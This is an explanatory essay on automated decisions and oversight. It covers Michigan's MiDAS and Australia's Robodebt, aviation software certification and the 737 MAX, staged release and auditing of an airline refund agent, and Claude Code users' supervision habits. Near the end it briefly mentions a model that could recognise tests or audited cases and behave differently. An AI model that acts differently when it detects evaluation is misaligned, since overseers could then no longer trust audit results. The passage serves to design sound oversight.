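Michigan's experience suggests that the real figures can be far worse. In 2013 the state began using a system called MiDAS to detect fraudulent unemployment claims. Until August 2015, MiDAS could issue fraud findings with no human involvement. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that fraud findings were upheld in only 8% of appeals.

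The fact that someone didn't appeal was not reliable evidence that they were guilty or that the system was working well. Michigan eventually reviewed 62,784 cases in which it had penalised someone who never appealed, and overturned 43,928 of them (70%), according to MIRS News Service. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) puts the refunds at $20.8 million.

Poor notice partly explains why people didn't respond. The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency didn't properly notify the people it accused, so they couldn't appeal in time. Theresa Martin, who had claimed benefits in 2013, told Northern Express that she "pretty much got a bill in the mail" for almost $9,000. The state later cleared her.

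Many of the fraud findings also rested on a false input. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency averaged them over the 13 weeks. If a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other eight, averaging would give her $500 in every week of the quarter. She would seem to have hidden wages in the eight weeks she claimed benefits. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that averaging was involved in 72% of the reversals in one large batch. A rule-checker would have passed these decisions, because the rule against claiming benefits while earning wages was sound.

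In the unappealed cases, the state overturned 85% of the fraud findings that MiDAS had made alone and 44% of those that an investigator had also handled. The investigators may have had different kinds of cases, so the gap isn't a clean measure of how much they helped. Still, 44% is a terrible error rate for fraud accusations, and a reason not to assume that requiring approval would have solved the problem.

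The State of Michigan said that most of the reversals involved people who had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to defraud anyone. That difference matters to someone facing a fraud penalty. Under a court-approved agreement, the state stopped collecting until its staff had reviewed each case individually and sent a new notice (Associated Press, 2017). This put the work of proving each case back on the agency.

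#### Robodebt

Australia made a similar mistake with many more people under a scheme that became known as Robodebt. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared welfare payments with tax records and asked people to explain income from years earlier when the two didn't seem to match. If someone didn't supply pay records, the government divided their annual income evenly across the year's fortnights and demanded repayment of the supposed debt.

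In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court, who approved a settlement with the victims, said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from roughly 381,000 of them, so nearly nine in ten had paid at least part of what was claimed. Some were presumably frightened, and others no longer had the payslips to show that the figure was wrong. Their payments, like the silence of the people in Michigan, were not evidence that the decisions were correct.

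An appeal system can work well for each person who uses it and still leave a faulty rule in place for everyone else. From 2017, members of an Australian administrative tribunal set aside several debts on appeal because averaged income didn't prove that the money was owed. The government didn't challenge those rulings in a higher court, but it kept averaging income. It conceded the point only in November 2019, when a test case reached the Federal Court.

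### When appeal is enough

An appeal process can replace prior approval if the person affected learns of the decision quickly, can tell from the notice if it is wrong, can dispute it with little effort, and loses nothing in the meantime that the organisation can't restore. The organisation must also bear the burden of proof once the person objects. These conditions are separate from any legal right to a review.

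Software can refuse a $60 delay refund without prior approval if the passenger can easily spot and correct a mistake. She knows when she landed, so a notice that gives the recorded arrival time lets her spot a false record at once. If she disputes the refusal by pressing a button, the airline has two days to show that its record is right or pay her. Waiting two days for $60 is annoying, but the harm is easily put right.

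Someone should examine the evidence before software accuses a person of fraud, because an appeal afterward is not enough protection. The accused person often can't see the evidence, may need documents she threw away, and faces penalties while she looks for them. An agency could improve matters by waiting to collect any money until an appeal is over, but that protects only the people who appeal.

Appeals also don't catch mistakes in the customer's favour, because hardly anyone will appeal against a refund they weren't owed. The airline has to find those mistakes by auditing its payments.

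When an appeal succeeds, the airline should look for everyone affected by the same error. If a passenger shows that the recorded arrival time of her flight was wrong, the software has probably refused other people on that flight too. The airline can pay them without waiting for each to complain.

A random sample of unappealed decisions can show whether the people who don't appeal are satisfied or have simply given up, which the appeal figures can't. At six minutes each, checking 200 refusals a month would take a clerk 20 hours and cost the airline $800. If the sample turns up many wrongful refusals and few wrongly refused passengers appeal, the refusals should go back to "approve first". In Michigan, a random sample of just 20 of the unappealed findings that MiDAS made alone would, on average, have contained 17 that the state later overturned.

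## How aviation authorities certify automation before it acts alone

An airline can check a sample of the refused claims that passengers didn't appeal, and pay those it wrongly refused. Fatal faults in an airliner have to be found earlier, so before a new type carries passengers, aviation authorities require the manufacturer to work out what each system could do wrong, how bad the result would be, and why it is unlikely enough to accept. This method has a good record over several decades, but it also allowed the Boeing 737 MAX into service with software that contributed to two crashes, which killed 346 people.

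### Severity first

The main U.S. rule for large aircraft is section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) revised in August 2024. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one acceptable way to comply. Engineers first list the aircraft's functions and the ways each could fail, regardless of what equipment will perform them. They then classify each failure by how severely it would affect the aircraft and the people in it.

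Failures of the same function can belong in different classes. If one pilot's airspeed display goes blank, the crew can use the other, and the failure may be minor. If both displays show the same wrong speed and nothing warns the crew, they could lose the aircraft.

The severity class determines how often the failure is allowed to happen. The last column of the table applies each limit to an imaginary fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 25 years.

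| Severity class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Events in the fleet's lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 | 75,000 |
| Major | A significant loss of safety margin, possibly with injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | 750 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million | 7 or 8 |
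| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion | 0.08 |

The figure of one in a billion goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that the design of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. Concorde's systems together should therefore cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours. Adding up the probability of every hazard was impractical, so the officials assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them, which gave each a limit of one per billion flight hours.

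If an aircraft had 100 such failures, each exactly at the limit, the fleet in the table would have seven or eight catastrophes. The FAA stresses that these numbers are not targets for accident rates. It has kept them because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. Meeting the limit is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

Much of the safety comes from a separate requirement that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the manufacturer thinks that failure is. An engineer can't satisfy this by arguing that one valve is extremely reliable, so the aircraft needs a second valve or some other protection. The requirement still protects passengers when a probability estimate is wrong.

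A backup gives little protection if it broke last month and nobody noticed. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that made the recent changes, addresses catastrophes that take two failures, either of which could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that further protection is impractical, and that the chance of the hidden failure being present is no more than 1 in 1,000. If the backup is at that limit, the main part may fail about once in a million flight hours:

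1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/1,000,000,000

Before the revision, the FAA's rules let it certify an aircraft that could be, without anyone knowing, one more failure away from disaster.

### Software is assured by how people develop it

Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails by counting failures among thousands of valves. Software doesn't wear out, but a mistake in its design produces the wrong result whenever certain circumstances arise, perhaps on every flight or once in twenty years. *Introduction to DO-178C*, by Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, explains that there is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for such mistakes. Testing can't supply one either, since a billion hours of testing is about 114,000 years.

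Authorities examine how the manufacturer developed the software, an approach called development assurance. The main guide is DO-178C, from the standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE. It requires more rigorous development for software that could contribute to more severe failures. *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* describes five levels, from A for catastrophic failures to E for those with no effect on safety. Level A software has to meet 71 objectives, level D software 26, and level E software none.

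Most of the objectives concern evidence that someone else can check. Developers write down what the software must do, trace each piece of code to a requirement, test every requirement and keep the results. At the higher levels, someone other than the author must do more of the checking.

The levels also differ in how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code. Suppose a refund program pays if a claim arrives on time and the flight was either cancelled or more than three hours late. At level C, the tests must run every line at least once. At level B, they must also make the rule come out both ways. At level A, they must show that each of the three conditions can change the result by itself. Four claims are enough:

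1. An on-time claim for a cancelled flight, which the program should pay
2. A late claim for the same flight, which it should refuse
3. An on-time claim for a punctual flight, which it should refuse
4. An on-time claim for a flight four hours late, which it should pay

A program that ignored the claim's date would pass the first, third and fourth tests but fail the second. This takes little work for one rule, but an aircraft's flight controls contain thousands of rules, and each needs requirements, tests, reviews and records.

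The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts DO-178C as one way to comply but does not require it. A manufacturer that chooses DO-178C must follow it in every applicable respect.

In *Explicate ’78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) set out the argument by which following DO-178C is supposed to make software acceptable. They observed that this argument relies fundamentally on the system's requirements and on a separate safety process. If those are wrong, software can comply fully with DO-178C and still do the wrong thing.

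### Automatic landing

A British Trident airliner made the first automatic touchdown on a commercial passenger flight in June 1965, but authorities approved automatic landings in very low visibility later and in stages.

Airlines still use categories based on these stages. In a Category I approach, the pilot normally has to see the runway or its lights by about 200 feet above the ground, or abandon the landing. In Category II the limit is about 100 feet. Category III goes lower, and in some operations the aircraft may touch down before the pilot has seen the runway. Each step requires better equipment on the aircraft, more training for the crew, and better lights and radio signals at the airport. An airline new to the lowest limits typically starts with higher ones and records the results of its automatic landings.

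An automatic landing system's behaviour after a fault matters more than how well it lands when everything works. A "fail-passive" system disconnects and leaves the aircraft steady, but the pilot must have enough visibility or height to take over or climb away. A "fail-operational" system has enough duplicated parts to finish the landing after one of them fails. If a fault occurs above a set height, usually 100 or 200 feet, the crew abandon the approach. Below that height, the remaining equipment completes the landing, because handing a blind landing to a surprised pilot at 50 feet would be more dangerous.

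The FAA tells engineers to assume, with a probability of 1, that the aircraft will encounter the conditions it was designed for, including Category III weather. The manufacturer therefore can't lower its risk estimate by pointing out that thick fog is rare.

An approval also covers the surroundings that the software depends on. In November 2011, a Singapore Airlines Boeing 777 made an automatic landing at Munich in weather good enough that the airport wasn't protecting its radio guidance beam from interference. A departing aircraft disturbed the beam just before touchdown, and the 777 followed it off the runway. Nobody was hurt. The system could land safely in worse weather, but that depended partly on the airport protecting the beam.

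An airline can design its refund software the same way. If the flight database stops responding, fail-passive software might hold its decisions and pass them to clerks. During a storm, when the clerks already have more cases than they can read, a second database would be better because it would let the software keep paying the simple claims.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them higher and further forward. When the wings met the air at a steep angle, the engines tended to lift the nose further, and the control column became lighter to pull than the rules allow. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a large surface on the tail. MCAS acted without asking or telling the pilots, which puts it near the top of the ten-level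 scale.

The first version of MCAS was meant for unusual high-speed turns and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. It acted only when it detected both a steep angle to the air and a strong turning force. After flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the turning-force requirement. MCAS could also act again five seconds after a pilot corrected it, and keep doing so for as long as the angle seemed too steep.

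It measured that angle with a single sensor, although the aircraft had two.

Boeing classed an unintended activation in normal flight as major. Under section 25.1309, a single failure may cause a major event if it is rare enough, so the design could pass with one sensor. If Boeing had classed the event as catastrophic, it would have had to add a second source of data, no matter how reliable the sensor was.

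The lower classification depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the movement as a runaway stabiliser, a fault they already trained for, and respond within seconds. Boeing tested this in a simulator, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the tests had moved the stabiliser without simulating the broken sensor that would cause the movement. The test pilots therefore didn't face the broken sensor's other effects, such as a vibrating control column and warnings that the speeds and altitudes disagreed. A House of Representatives committee later reported that in 2012 one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had described the result as catastrophic.

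Few people could have challenged the assumption. Boeing got the FAA to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA test pilots knew MCAS had been made more powerful, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training said they did not.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. A different crew had encountered the same fault on the same aircraft the evening before. With help from an extra pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the stabiliser's motor and completed the flight. The captain of flight 610 countered MCAS more than 20 times, then handed control to his first officer, who countered it less strongly. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

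The FAA reminded pilots of the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. That December it estimated that without a fix the fleet could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it allowed the aircraft to keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 another sensor failed, on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The crew switched off the stabiliser's motor as the procedure required, but by then the aircraft was going so fast that they couldn't turn the manual wheel that moves the stabiliser. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

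A catastrophic failure isn't supposed to happen even once in the combined lifetimes of all aircraft of a type. The MAX had the same catastrophic failure twice within two years of entering service, when airlines had fewer than 400 of them.

The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle rises sharply, and it can't move the stabiliser further than pilots can counter with the control column. Pilots must also train for it in a simulator.

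Only one of the three crews that met the fault kept control, and it had an extra pilot. Some defenders of the original design argued that a competent crew should have coped, since the procedure existed and that crew had succeeded. But a company can't justify a lower severity class by relying on a response that two out of three crews fail to complete.

The probability calculation was unlikely to expose the error because it, like the rest of the process, depended on the severity class already assigned. Optimistic assumptions about how pilots would respond lowered that class, which removed the need for a second sensor that would have protected the aircraft if those assumptions were wrong. The programmers could have followed DO-178C perfectly without fixing the problem, because MCAS worked as its requirements specified.

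Congress responded with a law in 2020. The FAA wrote part of it into the 2024 guidance, in which it asks manufacturers to document failures and pilots' response times clearly. If a design depends on the crew's response, the manufacturer should verify that the system gives the warning, that pilots will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act in time. The manufacturer should also consult pilots and specialists in human behaviour, and consider what happens if the crew respond wrongly or not at all.

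This is an improvement, though the guidance still relies heavily on assumptions about people. The FAA doesn't think anyone can yet reliably quantify the chance of crew error. Analysts may assume the crew will respond successfully if the warning seems recognisable and the workload isn't excessive. Misjudging either point could therefore still put a catastrophic failure in a less severe class.

### Software that learns from data

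DO-178C suits software whose developers can write down what it should do and then show that each part does it. Learned software, such as a neural network that recognises runways in camera images, gets its behaviour from training examples. Nobody can list everything that makes something look like a runway at dusk in the rain, so the training images partly replace written requirements.

The coverage tests also lose most of their value. The refund program above has three conditions to vary, but a typical neural network performs much the same arithmetic on every image, so one image can run nearly every line of its code. Testers could report complete coverage and know almost nothing about how the network handles the next image.

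In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) adds that machine-learning systems may be sensitive to changes in their surroundings, their data or the model itself. The agency wants evidence of how developers chose and labelled the data, whether the data represent real operations, and how the operator will notice when performance declines. The paper also sorts aviation AI into levels by how it relates to the person using it. The table adds what each level might mean for refunds.

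| EASA level | What the AI does | The refund request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision | Counts last month's claims by airport |
| 1, assistance | Supports a person's analysis or decision | Recommends a refund that the clerk pays |
| 2, teaming | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Pays while a clerk watches and can intervene |
| 3, advanced automation | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Pays overnight with nobody on duty |

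EASA published its first proposed AI rules on 10 November 2025. They cover AI-based assistance (level 1) and teaming between people and AI (level 2), according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025). Comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had not yet responded to them, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

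Europe has published proposed rules for learned software that works with a person, but only exploratory guidance for Level 3, where the software works alone. EASA (2026) released that guidance as a draft in June. It explores Level 3 for the first time, including operations where the human user is remote or absent. Manufacturers don't always have to wait for the final rules. EASA has already applied its earlier guidance for AI that supports pilots and controllers to individual projects, through special conditions written for each one.

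The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes learned AI, which is fixed before installation, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. It proposes introducing AI in small steps, starting with lower-risk uses to gain experience. It also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, because responsibility must stay with the people who design and operate it. SAE International and EUROCAE have worked for several years on a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for systems that contain machine learning. The standard focuses on models that are frozen after training, and it adds checks on the data and the trained model to the usual checks on requirements and code.

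Freezing the model is difficult for an airline office that rents a commercial language model. The airline can't inspect the training data, and the vendor may replace the model with a new version. The evidence the airline collected about the old version then no longer describes the model in use.

### One pilot at the controls

Airlines and manufacturers have also asked whether automation could replace a pilot for part of a flight. Under the proposal, one pilot would stay at the controls during cruise while the other rested, so long flights would need fewer pilots. Cruise is normally the quietest part of a flight, when the autopilot does nearly all the flying.

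An EASA study published in June 2025 concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that having one pilot fly while the other rests is as safe as having two at the controls. The pilot on duty might fall ill or become drowsy with no colleague there to notice. A resting pilot needs time after waking before she can think clearly, and the captain of Air France 447 reached the cockpit only after the aircraft had begun to fall. A lone pilot also has nobody beside her to catch her mistakes or take over while she uses the toilet.

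The study found that supporters of the arrangement had not shown it to be safe enough, and EASA puts the burden of proof on them. It did not prove that the arrangement would be dangerous. Better cockpits, with systems that detect a sleeping or unconscious pilot, might change the finding.

Most of the problems concern things the second pilot does without operating any controls. She has few official tasks in cruise, and software could probably do most of them, but they don't include noticing that her colleague has stopped talking or asking why he has just selected the wrong altitude. An insurer that wants to remove the second reviewer from its night shift should watch that reviewer work for a few weeks before relying on the job description, because she may be the person who remembers that a certain hospital always sends its forms late.

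### What an office can borrow

Starting with severity takes little effort. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in the wind. Its software may be complex, but it can fail in only a few ways, by giving a false alert, misleading information or no prediction. Similarly, a refund agent built on a large language model can pay too much, refuse a valid claim, act on the wrong account, tell the passenger something false, or stop working. A manager can list and grade these failures without understanding how the model works.

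Aviation's error limits suit office software less well. At 10,000 decisions a day, a limit of one error in a billion would allow the airline one wrong refund in about 274 years. For a $60 refund, an error rate of one in 100 may be tolerable, and a sample of a few hundred cases would show roughly whether the software achieves it. If the airline would accept a more serious failure only once in 10 million decisions, sampling can't confirm that the software meets the limit, because the failure would occur less than once every two and a half years. The airline should instead do what aircraft designers do and make sure that no single fault can cause the failure, for example by removing the relevant permission from the software or by requiring a second, independent record.

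Backups need testing as well. Suppose the automatic shut-off on the refund software breaks, on average, once in ten years without anyone noticing. Under the FAA's usual criterion for hidden faults, the failure rate multiplied by the time a fault can stay hidden should be no more than 1/1,000. If the airline tests the shut-off once a year, the result is 1/10, a hundred times too high. To meet the limit, it would have to test every three or four days. That would be too often for a person to do it, but a program could run the test every night.

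Next to each grade, the airline should record any assumptions it makes about how people will behave. If it grades wrongful refusals as minor because passengers will appeal, it should write that down, along with evidence that they do. Michigan's benefits agency would have struggled to provide such evidence. The airline should then test each assumption under the conditions in which the software is likely to fail. Pilots in Boeing's simulator coped with a moving stabiliser when nothing else was wrong. Similarly, a clerk who spots a wrong arrival time on a quiet morning may miss it when the database is down and 1,800 other cases are waiting.

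MCAS is also a warning about changes that seem to extend something already approved. If the airline raises the software's refund limit from $200 to $800, the possible loss on each payment grows fourfold, about the same factor by which Boeing increased MCAS's power. The airline should repeat the grading whenever the software gets a higher limit, a new permission or more customers, or loses one of the signals that used to restrain it. This needn't take long. For some changes to an aircraft, the FAA accepts a simple statement that the existing assessment still applies, though somebody has to check that it does before signing.

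The full level A process would waste money on most refunds, because the paperwork alone could cost more than the errors it prevented. A language model couldn't meet many of the objectives anyway. EASA suggests a more practical division for aviation software tools. A tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it needs more assurance if people rely on the output unchecked. An airline can therefore use an unproven model to draft refunds if a clerk works out each one independently. If it drops that check, it needs evidence that the model is reliable or a separate program that limits what the model can do.

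That separate program is the best place to spend money on aviation's methods. It may have only twenty rules, such as a $200 limit, a cap for each account and a ban on paying more than the fare. An engineer might need only a few days to test every condition in them. The results will stay valid when the vendor replaces the language model, as long as nobody changes the rules or the payment system they protect.

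## Testing the software and changing the threshold

An engineer can test every condition in the twenty fixed rules around a refund agent, but nobody can test the agent's language model that thoroughly. The airline has to judge the model by its decisions. It can do this in stages, giving the software more freedom only when measured results justify it.

### Four stages of release

It is safest to start in shadow mode, in which the software works on live cases but its decisions don't take effect. Clerks handle the refunds as before, without seeing the software's answers, and the airline compares the two afterwards. A disagreement doesn't show who was wrong, so a senior clerk reworks each disputed refund from the original records. Suppose the software and the clerks differ on 150 of 3,000 refunds, and she finds that the software was wrong in 60 and the clerks in 90. She should also check some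 of the cases where they agreed, since both may have relied on the same faulty flight record.

Shadow mode suits single decisions better than rebooking, where each decision affects the next. If the software picks the last seat on the 9 a.m. flight for one passenger and a clerk gives it to another, the software must base its next choice on the clerk's decision instead of its own. Shadow mode also doesn't test whether other systems carry out a decision correctly. The Delta passenger's request to cancel one flight of her round trip might have looked correctly handled in shadow mode, because no ticketing system would have acted on the software's decision.

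In the second stage, the software's decisions take effect once a clerk approves them. The airline can now compare what the clerk approved with what the ticketing and payment systems did.

In the third stage, clerks approve a random fifth of the decisions and the rest take effect immediately. The airline audits some of the unreviewed decisions and compares the software's error rate in the two groups. The rates should be about the same, because the clerks' cases were chosen at random. If the error rate is higher in the unreviewed group, the clerks may have been correcting the records before approving decisions, which nobody had counted as part of their job.

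| Stage | What the airline measures | What permits the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Errors by the software and by clerks, for each type of case | The software makes no more errors than the clerks, and no serious ones |
| Approval of everything | Decisions clerks change, planted errors they catch, and whether other systems did what they approved | Serious errors are rarer than the airline's limit, after allowing for those that clerks miss |
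| Approval of a random fifth | Errors in both groups, complaints, and the time staff need to undo a decision | The groups match, and staff can stop the software and reverse its decisions in a drill |
| Action alone within limits | Random audits, reversals and successful appeals | A higher limit or a new permission goes back to an earlier stage |

An organisation can also restrict who uses the software and which systems and tools it can access. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), suggests starting with trained users, approved tools and lower-risk internal systems. Its example is GovTech, the government's technology agency, which introduced coding agents in October 2025. At first, only GovTech employees could use them, on less critical systems and without connections to outside tools. During that phase, the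 agency built central logging and tested the controls it would need later. It has begun extending the agents to other agencies, with contractors to follow. The framework describes what GovTech learned but gives no error rate that would have stopped the expansion. An airline should set that rate in writing before it starts, because a manager who has already announced the next stage will tend to interpret most results as support for going ahead.

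### The rule of three

Suppose the airline will let its software cancel flights alone if it cancels the wrong one less than once in 1,000 times. Staff check 3,000 of its cancellations and find no mistakes. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of such a clean run would be

0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. Software that was any worse would be even less likely to pass. More generally, setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three: if n independent decisions show no harmful error, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

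The rule is most useful for serious errors. Software that gets one refund in a hundred slightly wrong will almost never produce 3,000 clean cases, so the airline should count ordinary errors and compare their rate with what it can tolerate. A single serious error, such as a wrong cancellation, in 3,000 cases raises the upper bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%. The airline would then need about 4,750 cases in total, with no other serious error, to support its original limit.

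The calculation also assumes that the clerks checking the cases notice every error. If they catch only 60% of errors, finding none in 3,000 cases supports a bound of 3 ÷ (3,000 × 0.6), or about 0.17%. If they catch 13.6%, as the testers of Claude Code did, the bound is about 0.74%, more than seven times the limit. An airline that didn't plant errors to test its clerks would not know which figure applied.

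### Why testing can't show one failure in a billion hours

Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures is about one per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, testers would need 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure to support that figure. With 1,000 copies running at once, the test would still take about 340 years.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start from a stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that met it would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure. They also consider fixing each bug as it appears and projecting the improvement. They apply this method to data on six programs, assuming each handles ten inputs a second and keeps improving at the same pace. Finding the last bug that must be fixed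 to meet the requirement would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* why the improvement slows down. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so testers spend longer and longer finding bugs that matter less and less. In one command and control system, nearly twelve times as much testing increased the estimated time to the next failure less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new bug, and running the program for a long time again seems to be the only way to become confident that it hasn't.

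Testing can still be useful for refunds. Littlewood and Strigini think it can often support accurate predictions when the reliability target is modest, and one serious error in 1,000 decisions is very modest by aviation's standards. Butler and Finelli also allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested much faster than they normally run. Refund software is a bit like this, since an airline could replay a year of stored requests in a few days.

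But the tester also has to know whether each answer is right, and for refunds that is the expensive part. At six minutes and $4 a case, working out the right answers for 3,000 refunds takes 300 hours and costs $12,000. The airline can afford that to support an error rate limit of one in 1,000, but supporting a limit of one in a million would cost $12 million.

### Where a clean record misleads

A large sample may contain very few of the people whom an error would hurt most. If 30 of the 3,000 cancellations involved children travelling alone, a record with no errors shows only that the error rate for them is below about 10%. To show that it is below 0.1%, the airline would need 3,000 such cases without an error. At 25 a day, that would take four months.

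For the rule of three to apply, errors also have to be independent. Suppose 3,000 refund decisions come from 60 delayed flights, and each flight's recorded arrival time decides every claim on it. The airline has then tested only 60 records, so it can conclude only that fewer than about 5% of records are wrong.

Conditions also change, and Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on the environment in which it runs. They knew of no way to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. A clean record from a quiet May is therefore weak evidence of how the software will perform in a December storm, when cases are more unusual and the flight database lags. Replaying requests from past storms would help, though the next storm will bring some new problems.

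The software's own actions can also hide its mistakes. For example, an airline's software might give away the seats of passengers it expects to miss their connections. A passenger who is told that her seat is gone stops running for the gate, so she never boards and the prediction looks correct. In shadow mode, the airline would have seen how many of these passengers arrive in time. Once the software is acting, the airline can keep a random 2% of these seats for their original passengers and count how many turn up. A few seats will go empty as a result. A similar test would be wrong where it could injure someone, for example by withholding a priority upgrade from a random 2% of the emergency patients the software would move up.

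### Auditing decisions that nobody reviewed

After release, the airline still needs to know how often the software is wrong when nobody reviews its decisions, and it can estimate this by auditing a random sample of them.

Suppose the software makes 9,200 decisions a day without review and normally gets 1% of them wrong. Each day an auditor draws 50 of them at random and redoes them from the original records, which takes five hours and costs $200. Over 30 days she checks 1,500 decisions and should find about 15 errors, or about 30 if the error rate doubles. The airline could investigate any month with 23 or more errors. At the normal error rate, chance alone would lead to an investigation in about one month in 30. A doubled error rate would lead to one in about nine months out of ten.

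The precision depends almost entirely on the number of cases she checks. An airline with ten times as many decisions would also need to check 1,500, so large organisations can audit a smaller share of their decisions. A small organisation with 1,500 decisions a month would have to check them all, and might as well review them beforehand.

A random sample will still contain few refusals and fewer medical cases, so the airline can draw a fixed number of cases from each type and weight the results by how common each type is. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) calls for safety tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. The airline should therefore choose cases only after the software has decided them, so that the software can't treat audited cases differently. In shadow mode, the software could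 recognize the test if it can see that its payments never go out, so the test environment should look like the real one.

### How people loosen control in practice

Few people follow a release plan like this with their own software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how users of Claude Code change their supervision over time. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn here is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

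Anthropic interprets this as users steadily coming to trust the agent and switching from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, because people who have watched an agent succeed on hundreds of tasks have learned something about its reliability, and a purely careless user would have little reason to interrupt more often.

Habit could produce similar numbers, however. Claude Code still asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the change may come from users finding the setting that turns the questions off, as Anthropic acknowledges. People who dislike the agent probably also stop using it before their 750th session, which would leave a more trusting group. The extra interruptions also have several possible explanations. A user who reviews each step can stop the agent by refusing approval, while one who approves automatically has to interrupt it. Experienced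 users may also take on harder tasks. Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of interruptions, but in 17% they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

In Anthropic's later experiment, testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. Habit fits this result better than earned trust does, because the agent can't have earned much more trust within an hour or two, especially while it was proposing dangerous commands. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher could check whether users loosen control mainly on the kinds of task where the agent has done well, and tighten it after a mistake. Earned trust should produce that pattern, whereas habit would lead users to loosen control on every kind of task.

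The data can't show how much each explanation contributes, but an organisation can act without knowing this. It can prevent individual users from making the choice, and automate a clerk's approvals only when the measured error rate is low enough.

The study also covered nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If that is right, requiring approval for every irreversible action would interrupt an agent about once in 125 actions, which most offices could manage. But Claude itself classified the actions, from limited context, and nearly half of them were in software engineering, where people can often test work before releasing it. An airline's agent, which mostly sends messages and moves money, would probably take irreversible actions much more often.

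### Autonomy that software has to earn

Official guidance increasingly recommends that organisations relax approval requirements once an agent has been shown to be reliable. Bengio and colleagues call for this "graduated autonomy". They want developers to use performance data to adjust the level of autonomy instead of fixing it in advance, and the organisation using the agent to set the conditions for expanding or restricting it. They also cite an AWS scheme in which systems start with mandatory human oversight and automatically lose autonomy after a security event.

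The principle is sensible, but it doesn't specify how much reliability is enough or who should measure it. IMDA warns that people over-trust a system especially when it has been reliable, and that a low rate of human overrides may mean reviewers are rubber-stamping. A manager applying graduated autonomy could take the same low rate as proof that the agent needs less oversight. Reviewers will also tend to grow less careful during a long period without problems, so their approvals become weaker evidence of reliability even as the case for relaxing approval seems to grow. Planted errors and independent audits avoid this problem because neither relies on the reviewer's approvals.

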